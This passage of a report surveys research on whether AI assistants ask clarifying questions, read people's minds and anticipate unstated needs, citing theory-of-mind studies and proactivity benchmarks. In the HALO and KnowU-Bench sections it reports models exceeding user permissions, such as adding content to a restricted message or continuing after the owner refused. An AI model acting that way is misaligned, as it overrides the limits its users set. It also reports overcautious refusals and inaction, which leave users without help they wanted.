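An assistant can also help without finding out the user's goal. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and stops when the next step is a real choice. Similarly, a travel assistant could fill in her landing time and her friend's address on a taxi app and leave her to press the button.

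### Do language models ask when they should?

LLMs can ask questions, but several recent studies find that they too often guess instead. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions after removing the detail that showed what each question referred to. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time, and this rate varied little between models. When a model answered both the full and the incomplete version of a question, it got only the full version right in 97 cases and only the incomplete version right in 20, so guessing led to more mistakes.

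Models also tend to ask late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with important information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In sessions with questions, the first came on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A question about which car to book is less useful once the assistant has booked one. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures may not describe today's best assistants.

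*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that LLMs recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it, so failing to notice that something is missing doesn't seem to be the main cause. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that this is partly because developers usually train models on people's ratings of single responses. A clarifying question may look less helpful than an answer when raters don't see the rest of the conversation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason harder, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answers.

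Telling a model to ask is not enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about everything or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers treat when to ask and how to ask as linked skills, and train a model with a separate reward for each. The reward for how to ask favors questions whose answers make the right response more likely, and the reward for when to ask depends on whether the query was actually ambiguous.

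Even a well-timed question helps only if the model uses the answer. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a detector that reads a model's internal activity and makes the model ask a question when information seems to be missing. The detector did almost as well on the final task as one that was given the right moments to ask. But across four models, neither better timing nor asking questions at all reliably improved on letting the model carry on as usual. They conclude that most of the remaining problem is in how models use the answers.

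### How to tell whether an interruption was worth it

The traveller's assistant also has to decide whether to speak when she has said nothing to it. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, Tao An's 2026 survey of always-on assistants, organises the research around a rule close to Horvitz's, that an assistant should intervene only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. An finds that two bodies of work on this question have rarely cited each other. Between 1999 and 2017, researchers carefully measured the harm interruptions do, but had no machines that could do much with the results. Since 2024, others have built capable assistants and rediscovered some of these harms, such as false alarms and mental effort, without bringing them together.

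The gap matters because the thresholds depend on the burden of asking, which the traveller's example sets at an invented value of 1. Some evidence suggests that timing makes a large difference. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) cites a two-week study of 18 people who accepted identical suggestions three times more often at moments they considered appropriate than at moments they didn't. But people can accept a suggestion without benefiting from it, and the same participants both judged the moments and decided whether to accept.

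One argument is that the lack of a good measure is holding the field back. Researchers on mobile health apps can send a prompt at randomly chosen moments and check its effect on a validated short-term outcome. Developers of an assistant that might help with anything have no agreed, validated outcome to train it on. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) reports that tests of timing often use artificial conversations and count a single moment as correct. It instead compares an assistant's timing in group chats with the judgments of the people taking part. That seems a better standard, though it still measures what people prefer and not whether the interruption helped them.

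### Has a helper who asks anticipated anything?

One objection is that asking well takes the intuition it was meant to replace. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026) points out that the same visible scene can mean different things depending on the place, the person's state and the social norms. Whether a question is welcome depends on these things too. "Can you afford a taxi?" might get the assistant the information it needs but offend the traveller. People also don't always answer frankly. A guest who says "Please don't go to any trouble" may be hoping that someone will, but the calculation above relied on her answer settling the matter.

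This objection is right about part of the skill. The assistant must think of the car before it can ask about it, and it has no formula for working out how much a question will bother someone. But a rough estimate is often enough. A text message that the traveller can ignore until she lands is unlikely to bother her much, even if the assistant knows little about her mood.

A helper can anticipate a need and still ask about it, because anticipation includes offering to meet a need that someone has not stated. Mrs Wilson would probably not count asking as anticipation, since she has the food ready before anyone mentions being hungry. But an assistant that tells a traveller, "The trains will have stopped by then. Shall I book you a car?" has already noticed the problem and found a solution. If it asks only "Is there anything you need?", the traveller has to do both.

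Good human helpers ask too. The Excel experts became more useful when they stopped assuming they knew what people wanted, and a new housekeeper would ask how the family takes its tea. But the family would expect her to remember the answer. Similarly, an assistant that still asks about the car after ten late flights has learned little from the earlier ones.

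## Do machines read people as well as people do?

The better an assistant reads people, the less often it has to ask them what they want. The obvious comparison is with a perceptive person. Psychologists have measured how well people can tell what others think and want, and found that people are worse at it than they assume.

### The human standard

The psychologist William Ickes developed the best-known test of how well people read each other. Two people talk while a hidden camera films them. Each then watches the recording alone, stops it wherever they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Then each watches it again and guesses what the other was thinking or feeling at the points where the other stopped it. Independent judges score how closely the guesses match what was written down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*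 explains that Ickes measures only the result and leaves open how people arrive at their guesses. His test is therefore fair for machines too.

According to Ickes, strangers score about 20% on average, and close friends and married couples only about 30% to 35%, where 100% would mean that every guess matched. A chapter in his collection *Empathic Accuracy* covers why friends understand each other better than strangers do. In one experiment, Ickes and Linda Stinson traced the advantage mainly to what friends already knew about each other's lives.

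The scores are low partly because the test is hard. A guest who is wondering whether she left the oven on may show no sign of it, unlike a tired guest who yawns. But people also struggle with simpler questions about those they know best. When a patient is too ill to decide on treatment, doctors often ask a surrogate, such as a relative, what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, covered 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role, or if the two had already discussed the patient's wishes.

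That last finding seems to count against asking people, but *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) may help explain it. The paper reports 25 experiments on perspective taking, or imagining oneself in another person's place. Participants tried to recognise emotions from faces and postures, spot fake smiles and lies, or predict what their partners liked. Perspective taking did not consistently make their judgments more accurate, and if anything made them slightly less accurate. In a separate survey of 336 people, about two-thirds expected it to improve such judgments.

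The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others first spent five minutes either writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it or asking their partner about the opinions.

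| What the predictor did first | Answers exactly right (of 20) | Answers they thought they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the opinions | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asked about all the opinions | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Random guessing would have produced about three exact answers. Even the partners who asked about everything missed more than half, partly because they had to turn a spoken answer into a number. Asking helped only with the opinions the couple discussed. This may be why earlier conversations helped the surrogates so little. A patient who once said she didn't want to be a burden has not said whether she would accept a ventilator for a week.

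Everyone in the experiment was overconfident, including those who had asked. How well people felt they knew their partners was almost unrelated to how well they predicted the answers, much as Kahneman's confidence in his judgments of officer candidates had little to do with their accuracy.

These results weaken the argument that a machine must resemble people to read them. Extra effort to imagine a partner's views did not improve accuracy, but five minutes of asking questions improved it considerably, and a machine can ask questions without having had human experiences such as tiredness or love. The results don't refute simulation theory, because the people who received no instructions may have imagined their partners' views anyway.

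### Predicting a particular person

Before LLMs existed, computers were already better than friends at one kind of judgment about people. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported a study of 86,220 volunteers who had completed a personality questionnaire and shared their Facebook likes. A statistical model used the likes to predict each person's questionnaire scores. Its predictions correlated with those scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for friends' ratings. The model needed about 10 likes to do better than a work colleague and about 300 to do better than a spouse.

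This supports the view that reading people depends largely on learned patterns, since the model had no body, upbringing or conversation to use. Both results are modest, though. Squaring the correlations shows that the model accounted for about 31% of the variation between people and the friends for about 24%. Knowing someone's personality is also not the same as knowing what they need. If the traveller is conscientious, she is more likely to have already booked a car, but the assistant can't determine from that whether she has.

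More recent work predicts individual answers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to an LLM and asked it to answer a long social survey as that person would. People don't answer such surveys consistently, so the researchers had participants take it twice, two weeks apart, and used each person's consistency as the standard. For example, if someone repeats 80% of her answers and the model matches 68% of her answers, the model scores 68/80, or 85%.

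The models averaged about 85% by this measure, and about 71% when they received only facts such as age, sex and political views. An assistant can therefore achieve most of this accuracy by treating someone as a typical member of her group, and it gains the rest by listening to her. That helps an assistant meeting someone for the first time, but the traveller's friends would mainly notice the cases where she isn't typical.

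Park and colleagues did not ask the participants' friends or spouses to make the same predictions, so their study doesn't show whether the models read participants better than people close to them would. Treatment choices allow a closer comparison. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) reported a preliminary analysis in which a simple rule, based on what most people want in similar circumstances, predicted patients' choices about as accurately as relatives did. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, using an LLM trained on a patient's own messages and other writing.

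Although a rule and a relative may be equally accurate overall, they make different mistakes. The rule is always wrong about people with unusual wishes, while a relative makes more varied mistakes and may know about the unusual wish. Collins's argument has some force here, because what a family knows about one of its members may never have been recorded. But the surrogates' 68% accuracy suggests that families know less of this than they think, or fail to use it.

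### Feelings on paper

LLMs do better than most people on written tests of emotional intelligence. Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five such tests in 2025. A typical question describes a situation, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's work, and asks what the person feels or how best to respond. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. GPT-4 also wrote new questions that were about as difficult as the originals.

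The answer keys come from experts and psychological theory, so a high score means knowing what people tend to feel and what usually helps. A model can score well without knowing that this particular colleague would rather nobody mentioned what happened. Even so, the result counts against the stronger claims of Dreyfus and Weizenbaum. If knowing what a humiliated or grieving person is likely to feel required having human needs, the models should have done badly.

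*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the same point by testing language models for cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling), which people usually have together. The models did well on standard tests of cognitive empathy but significantly worse than people on tests of affective empathy. A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it feels anything, but the experiment shows that a system can identify feelings without presenting itself as sharing them.

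Real conversations are messier than test questions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Groh, 2025) compared experts, paid online workers and LLMs as judges of 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The LLMs agreed with the experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with each other, and they were more reliable than the online workers. An LLM can apparently tell a comforting reply from a clumsy one about as well as a trained observer can, at least when it has the transcript.

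*HEART* (2026) compared people with LLMs in emotional support dialogues and found that some models came across as more empathetic than the average human, mostly because of their warm, fluent style. People used more varied strategies and inferred more from the context. *HEART* concludes that LLMs reproduce the form of empathy more faithfully than its function. For example, someone whose father has just died may need company, a meal or time alone, and a reply can sound kind even if it offers the wrong one.

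### The chocolate in the cupboard

The longest dispute about whether machines read minds concerns the false-belief test, a story that psychologists devised for young children. Maxi puts some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out. While he is away, someone moves it to a green one. Children are asked where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know the chocolate has moved. Younger children tend to say the green one, and most learn to answer correctly at around four. The test shows whether someone can distinguish what another person believes from what is true.

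Kosinski tested LLMs on 40 false-belief tasks that a research assistant wrote for the study, so that the models could not have memorised them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

Tomer Ullman disagreed in 2023, based on tests that made small changes to the stories. In one standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still said she believed it held chocolate, even though she could now see the popcorn. Ullman argued that a system that fails such a simple variation probably isn't tracking beliefs at all, and that its failures should count for more than its successes.

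A much larger comparison in 2024 was more favourable to machines. James Strachan and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models against 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, irony, hints and misdirection. It did badly on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising, such as criticising curtains that the host has just bought. Asked whether the speaker had known about the curtains, GPT-4 tended to answer that there was not enough information. When the researchers asked instead whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not, it usually answered correctly. Its mistakes therefore came from overly cautious answers rather than an inability to make the inference.

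The two disputes show that test performance can overstate or understate a model's competence. GPT-3.5 performed well on the standard story but could not follow beliefs reliably, while GPT-4 performed badly on faux pas even though it could work out what the speaker knew. Researchers found both gaps only when they changed the story or the question.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated Ullman's exercise with new stories and newer models, most of which write out their reasoning before answering. The models handled most of the variations. All of them coped with a see-through shoe box of toys labelled "nike shoes", although Claude with its reasoning turned off and Grok-3-mini earned only partial credit on some questions about it.

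The models failed on two stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back into the room, the flower is in plain view on the suitcase, but every model answered that he would look for it on the chest. The other story was similar, with a transparent bag and an aquarium. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the solution is obvious only to someone who can picture the room.

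That may be right, but the story is also ambiguous. Readers learn that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away and have to say where he "will look", which could lead them to think of the moment before he sees anything. de Haan and colleagues did not compare the models with people on this story, and some people would surely have said the chest too.

The more worrying evidence in their paper comes from results another team had published. A set of reworded false-belief stories included some in which the character's belief was true. The table shows how often four models were right about each kind of story.

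| Model | Stories with a false belief | Stories with a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 99.5% | 28.5% |

o1-preview and o3-mini, both reasoning models, almost never missed a false belief, but they also saw false beliefs where there were none. They seem to have recognised a famous type of puzzle and supplied its usual answer, as other models did with the car and the goat. An assistant with this habit would keep telling the traveller that the trains have stopped, even after she had mentioned it herself.

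### Acting on what someone believes

All these tests ask a model to describe what a character thinks. An assistant also has to use that knowledge, and a model that can do the first may fail at the second. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested small models that anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B identified what characters knew or believed in 99.4% of short stories, but correctly predicted what they would do next in only 28.9%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model tended to pick the wrong one. A similar mistake would be to recognise that a traveller doesn't know the last train has left, yet expect her to go straight to the taxi rank.

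Reminding the model of the character's state of mind raised the second figure to 63.2%, so the model evidently had much of the ability but failed to apply it. That matters to researchers, who want to know what training has produced, but it doesn't help the traveller, because she can't be expected to remind her assistant of what she believes.

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models, including leading ones, in a game designed to be unlike anything in their training data. The model plays on a team with a character called B. It reads who enters and leaves a room and which objects people move between a bag, a box and a basket. It is then told who must name the contents of one container. A right answer earns the team a point. The model can do nothing, or it can take a half-point penalty to tell someone what is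 in the container or ask them.

To play well, the machine should tell B about a change that happened while B was out of the room, and stay silent when B already knows. It should also ask when its own information may be out of date, and avoid helping an opponent. The game is a simplified version of an assistant's problem because it includes a reason to say nothing.

Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, without writing out their reasoning. Newer models matched people at judging what others knew, but still could not tell when they themselves lacked information. When Ackerman let the models reason first, the best were nearly perfect at everything tested. The biggest improvement was in not telling B things that B already knew, which models tended to do without reasoning.

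Only ten people took the same test, all recruited through online groups for AI alignment researchers, and Ackerman uses their results only to show that the tasks are clear and possible. But the models' scores are hard to explain as memorised answers. Models that answered at once did worse when the characters' knowledge changed more often, while adding irrelevant events had little consistent effect, which suggests that these models were keeping track of beliefs. Collins and Thorne expect LLMs to fail at new questions that depend on social judgement, and Ackerman's game includes at least a simple form of such questions.

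*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt et al., 2026) found a wider gap between models. In its game, two players, each with a profession, see the same four words and must choose the same one without communicating. A nurse and a pilot might see one word linked to nursing, one to flying, one loosely linked to both and one common word linked to neither. If each knows the other's profession, they should choose the shared word. If only the nurse knows, she should choose the pilot's word, since the pilot has no reason to think of nursing. If neither knows, both should choose the unrelated word.

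Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when one player knew more than the other, usually because they didn't account for the other player's missing information. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was instructed to consider what the other player knew. The game has no human scores for comparison, and the models were coordinating with other models, which may be easier or harder than reading a person.

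*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on two games. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee does well by predicting the employer, who is also predicting the employee. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but matched the human players once the researchers told it to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own. The second game was a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying cunning, and GPT-5 scored higher than the average of 184 people.

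The opponents in both games were computer programs, although the human players believed they were facing a person. So GPT-5 was better than people at working out an opponent's strategy from its moves, which is only part of reading people. Playing rock-paper-scissors against a program doesn't test whether GPT-5 can recognize the feelings behind what people do, such as when someone changes the subject out of embarrassment.

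Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two small models as they read false-belief stories. One probe recovered what the character believed and another recovered what was true, so the models represented the two separately. Millière and Buckner caution that a probe shows only that information is present, and that researchers must alter the information and see the answers change to show that the model uses it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) combines evidence from inside models with stories designed to rule out shortcuts such as repeating the last place mentioned.

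*Agentic Large Language Models*, which appeared in October 2026, still describes the success of leading models on these tests as brittle. That description was fair for the models Ullman tested and remains fair for small ones. It fits the best models less well, since with time to reason they handle new situations, including those involving true beliefs, about as well as the people who have been tested. Ullman's method of altering the stories has held up better than his conclusion, because it revealed the reasoning models' tendency to find false beliefs where there were none.

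### Hints, tone and silence

People often hint at what they need. "It's a bit warm in here" may be a request to open the window, and "Wow, everything is so clean now!" means the opposite if there is flour all over the kitchen floor. De Haan and colleagues used the flour story in a test that also covers lies, white lies, jokes and double bluffs. The models made no mistakes on most of these categories. Claude and Grok-3-mini got the flour story wrong because they considered sarcasm but decided that the father in the story might not have noticed the mess. GPT-5 got every story right.

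*Jev-ToM* (2026) includes 383 questions on social pragmatics, roughly what people mean beyond their literal words. DeepSeek V4-Flash answered 89.9% correctly and GPT-5.6 Luna 84.9%, but GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, scored 82.5%. It seems more likely that questions like these no longer separate strong models from weak ones than that models have barely improved at understanding hints in three years, since results on questions about beliefs changed so much over the same period.

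Written stories also come with the relevant details already selected. Someone chose to mention the flour, whereas a person standing in the kitchen has to notice it among everything else. Vignettes therefore mostly remove the relevance problem described earlier. High scores on them are evidence against the claim that machines cannot work out what a described person thinks or feels, but they provide almost no evidence on Dreyfus's original question about noticing what matters.

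Writing also leaves out the face and voice, though it is not obvious how much this matters. The psychologist Judith Hall recounts that Archer and Akert gave people only a transcript of the scenes in another test of social perception and concluded that the words contributed nothing to accuracy. *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy* (Kraus, 2017) reports five experiments with 1,772 participants in which people read emotions better from a voice alone than from sight alone or from sight and sound together. Kraus suggests that people often express their feelings deliberately through the voice, and that listening without watching lets others concentrate on it.

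If so, a machine that receives only text loses the most useful channel, while one that can hear but not see may lose little. This would soften Weizenbaum's point about bodies, because a machine would need a microphone and practice, not a hand, to hear that someone is exhausted. But nearly all the machine tests above use text, so they provide very little evidence about whether models can hear such things. A direct comparison would involve playing Ickes's recordings to a model and scoring its guesses the same way as a friend's.

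Until models face tests like that, people keep an advantage wherever the words are the least informative part of a conversation. When the traveller phones to ask if midnight is too late, her host hesitates for two seconds before saying, "No, of course not, come whenever you like." The invitation looks sincere in a transcript, but the traveller takes the pause to mean that midnight is too late and starts looking for a hotel.

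## Do AI assistants find needs nobody has stated?

The host's pause on the phone helped the traveller only because she noticed and acted on it. Most tests of theory of mind give the model a question about a character's mind, but an assistant in daily use has to notice without being asked that something needs doing. Researchers have recently built benchmarks for this skill, and several companies now sell assistants that are meant to have it.

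### How to hide a need

To test whether an assistant finds an unstated need, a researcher has to know what the need is, so most benchmarks invent one. The designers write down what a fictional user needs, leave it out of the user's request, and put evidence of it where the assistant can look. A second language model often simulates the user.

*π-BENCH* (2026) contains 100 tasks of this kind for five fictional users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each has 20 sessions with the assistant, and what they say in one session often matters in a later one. In one task, the researcher asks for a week's meal plan with each meal costing 20 to 30 yuan. The designers gave this user seven further requirements, which the request doesn't mention:

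1. The plan should suit the user's build (about 175 cm, 68 kg and 17% body fat) and their aim of gaining muscle.
2. It should give daily totals for protein, fat and carbohydrate.
3. It should be a readable table.
4. It should name specific foods for every meal.
5. The food should come from campus cafeterias, nearby shops or common takeaway services.
6. It should give the protein, fat and carbohydrate in each meal.
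7. Every meal should have a backup.

The assistant had a fair chance of inferring several of these. In an earlier session about muscle-building equipment, the user had described their build and shown that they liked tables and backup plans.

After each reply, the simulated user checks which requirements the assistant has met. If the assistant asks a question aimed at one of the others, the user answers it. If it does neither, the user brings up a missing requirement, and the conversation goes on until none is left. The proactivity score is the share of requirements that the assistant found for itself:

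$$\text{Proactivity} = \frac{\text{requirements met unprompted} + \text{requirements asked about}}{\text{all hidden requirements}}$$

A separate completeness score measures how much of a checklist the work satisfies, however the assistant learned what to do.

DeepSeek V3.2's first meal plan respected the budget and used food sold near the campus, but it didn't account for the user's build. The user had to supply body measurements, then ask for daily totals, figures for each meal and backups. DeepSeek found only three of the seven requirements, yet it satisfied seven of the eight checklist items. Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the same request. It first gave a table of specific meals that allowed for the muscle gain, though the user still had to ask for nutritional figures and backups.

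An assistant can therefore finish a job well after making the user do most of the thinking. Across all the tasks, Kimi K2.5 had the median completeness score of the nine models, 62%, but the lowest proactivity score, 43%. GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score, 67%, and the median was 58%. Each model found only 8% to 12% of the hidden requirements by asking questions, which fits the earlier evidence that language models ask too little.

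Some of these requirements are needs only in a loose sense. Someone trying to gain muscle may be worse off with too little protein, but they don't need a table. The proactivity score also has no penalty for unwanted help, so an assistant could add ten useless extras to the meal plan without lowering its score.

### Answering the next question early

ProActEval, a benchmark in *Anticipate and Learn*, tests whether an assistant can predict what a user will ask later in a conversation. It has 200 scenarios in 40 fields, each with a list of facts and an ordered list of questions for a simulated user to ask. The designers mark some questions as predictable once the user has asked an earlier one. In one scenario, a 23-year-old analyst has just received a first pay cheque and asks how much the employer adds to staff retirement savings. The assistant could predict that the analyst will next ask how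 to enrol and how long they must stay with the employer to keep the money. If it explains both straight away, the simulated user skips those questions.

ProAct, the assistant that prepares material in the gaps between messages, anticipated 703 of the 1,572 predictable needs, or 45%. An adapted version of an earlier method, ProactiveAgent, anticipated 32, or 2%. The simulated users still had to ask in 8.1 turns per conversation with ProAct, compared with 8.4 with ProactiveAgent and 9.1 with an assistant that only answered questions. ProAct therefore anticipated about three more needs per conversation than ProactiveAgent but saved the user only about a third of a question. One explanation in the paper is that the last few unmet needs can keep a conversation going however many others the assistant has covered.

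The scenario also makes prediction easier than in real life, because the simulated user always asks the listed questions. A real analyst might lose interest in pensions after the first answer, and would then waste time reading about enrolment.

### After the user says the job is done

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on what an assistant does when the user has finished. In one example, a user who has been preparing an event installation says the paperwork is final and mentions loading the hatchback after work the next day. One model wishes the user a safe drive, while another suggests loading the projector stand and extension cord last so that they come out first.

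The benchmark has 198 conversations with 624 scored moments. Early in a conversation, the assistant has to infer a need from a single detail. In the middle it has to combine several details, and at the end it has to add something useful after the user signals that the task is complete. A planning model writes the marking criteria before the assistant replies, so nobody can fit them to the answer, and the assistant sees only the conversation.

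The 16 models did fairly well until the task was done. The best pass rate was 73% for the early moments (Qwen3.5-397B) and 75% for the middle ones (GPT-5.5). After the task was done, GPT-5.5 was again the best but passed only 37% of the time, and 14 of the 16 models passed less than 20%. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classified, the assistant repeated what it had already delivered, and in another 44% it closed with a pleasantry or a general offer of help. Strength in other areas was a poor predictor of results on this part of the test. Kimi K2.6 roughly matches GPT-5.5 on several coding and mathematics benchmarks, but it passed only 7% of the final moments.

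Harfi and colleagues conclude that the models have the ability but don't use it by default. As evidence, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the marking criteria and had it answer again. People preferred the new answers in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This is good evidence that people like such help when they see it, but weaker evidence of an unused ability, because the criteria were specific to each moment and may have revealed which detail to pick up. GPT-4.5 needed similar help in the imitation game.

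GPT-5.5's lead over the next model is also uncertain. It was 25 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, but only 8 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5 with Kimi K2.6.

A more basic problem is that *ProactBench* counts a friendly goodbye as a failure. Someone who has just finished a long job may want to stop, and a good assistant would sometimes just say goodbye.

### Help nobody wanted

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives models credit for leaving people alone. The models operate a simulated Android phone and can see a log of what its owner has done, but not the owner's profile. In 64 of the 192 tasks, there is no instruction. The model receives the time, the place and the state of the phone, and must decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. When the owner arrives at the office in the morning, for example, the right choice may be to order coffee, offer to order it, or do nothing. The same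 situations recur with a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother, so a rule that suits the average person will sometimes fail.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 60% of all tasks, the most of the 11 models, while the median model completed 29%. In the tasks without instructions, Claude succeeded 44 times and failed 20 times. In twelve of the failures it intervened when the owner's habits did not justify it, and in only four did it miss an opportunity. It had trouble operating the phone in three others, and once it carried on after the owner had refused. Qwen3.5-397B was the best at staying silent when it should, but it was too cautious and acted in only 32% of the cases that called for action.

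All these scores depend at least partly on rules or on judgments by other language models. In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 20 people judge 8,000 responses from ten models. The 400 scenarios concern 50 fictional people, each with email, a calendar, chats, a wallet and stored records. Each scenario unfolds over four to six events, and the researchers test the assistant at different points. The assistant can search the records with no time limit, then stays silent, alerts the user, prepares something, or carries out an action that affects the outside world. The judges accepted silence when it was the right choice.

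The table gives results for seven of the ten models, as percentages of each model's 800 responses. One response could be both too early and excessive.

| Model | Acceptable | Stayed silent | Silent when help was due | Acted too early | Did too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9 | 30.1 | 7.4 | 10.5 | 7.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 31.8 | 6.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
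| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 56.6 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 24.3 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8 | 3.9 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 19.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 26.3 | 14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 17.3 |

The ten models averaged 55%. Of the responses the judges rejected, 61% came too early, went too far, or both. The two best models stayed silent almost a third of the time, while most of the others hardly ever did. In 623 identical situations, Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash. Compared with Flash, it gained 6 points from extra interventions that the judges accepted, but lost 21 points by speaking when it should have stayed silent.

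The benchmark gives an assistant credit for staying silent, but its user mostly notices the interruptions. The judges rejected about 28% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's interventions and almost half of the average model's. At Gemini's rate, an assistant that interrupted ten times a day would be wrong nearly three times.

An assistant can exceed its permission while appearing thorough. In one scenario, the stored permission allows the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the judge accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning. Among well-timed responses that were rejected, about half of the reminders contained too little information to be useful, and about three-quarters of the actions went beyond what the user had allowed.

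The exact share of early interventions depends on the test's design. Pei and colleagues included in every scenario a point at which helping would be premature, and they warn that their mix of cases does not show how often such errors happen in everyday use. They also told each model that it was a proactive agent, which may have encouraged it to act. Still, *KnowU-Bench* used quite different tasks and scoring, and its best model also erred mainly by intervening too much.

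### Invented people with invented needs

Invented users are useful because researchers can put every model in the same situation and know what the right answer is supposed to be. A model's failure is informative when the evidence was in the files, and so is a pattern of failures across thousands of cases.

Success is harder to interpret, because the designers decide which needs exist. In *HALO*, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scenarios, and human reviewers sent 111 of the 400 back for revision. Needs that one language model generates may be unusually easy for another to predict. The scenarios also tend to leave out needs that nobody thought of, such as those of a traveller whose father is collecting her.

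The simulated user in *π-BENCH* also fills in whatever the assistant has missed, for as many turns as it takes, whereas a real person might give up after the second attempt and make their own meal plan. *HALO* tests each moment separately, so three bad suggestions in a row count no more heavily than three a month apart, although a real user would probably turn the assistant off after three in a row. Simulated users also have clearly defined needs, but real people often don't know exactly what they need.

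The main results of these benchmarks compare models with each other, not with good human assistants. A perceptive secretary with the same files would not score 100%, because people disagree about unrequested help. Harfi and colleagues asked people to mark a sample of answers, and the majority mark matched the model judge's exactly in 29 of 45 cases, though the two rarely differed by more than one grade. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 73% may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, but without a human score we can't tell how close.

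### From morning cards to always-on agents

OpenAI took an early step towards unprompted help in September 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse. Each night, Pulse researched topics suggested by the user's chats and feedback, and in the morning it presented the results as cards. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default. With these connected, Pulse might draft a meeting agenda or remind someone to buy a birthday present, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025).

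The announcement also warned of suggestions that "miss the mark", such as tips for a project the user had already completed. The research assistant Gumbo, which learned about people from their screens, made the same mistake. This is easy to do because a record of someone's activity shows what interests them more clearly than whether they have finished.

Before launching Pulse, OpenAI tried it with college students. One had been talking to ChatGPT about planning time off during a grant period in Taiwan. Pulse suggested planning around the dates when train tickets go on sale, which the student described as several steps ahead of the conversation. That is a good example of anticipation, though OpenAI picked it. OpenAI also reports that many students began to find Pulse useful once they started telling it what they wanted to see, so part of the benefit for them came from making requests.

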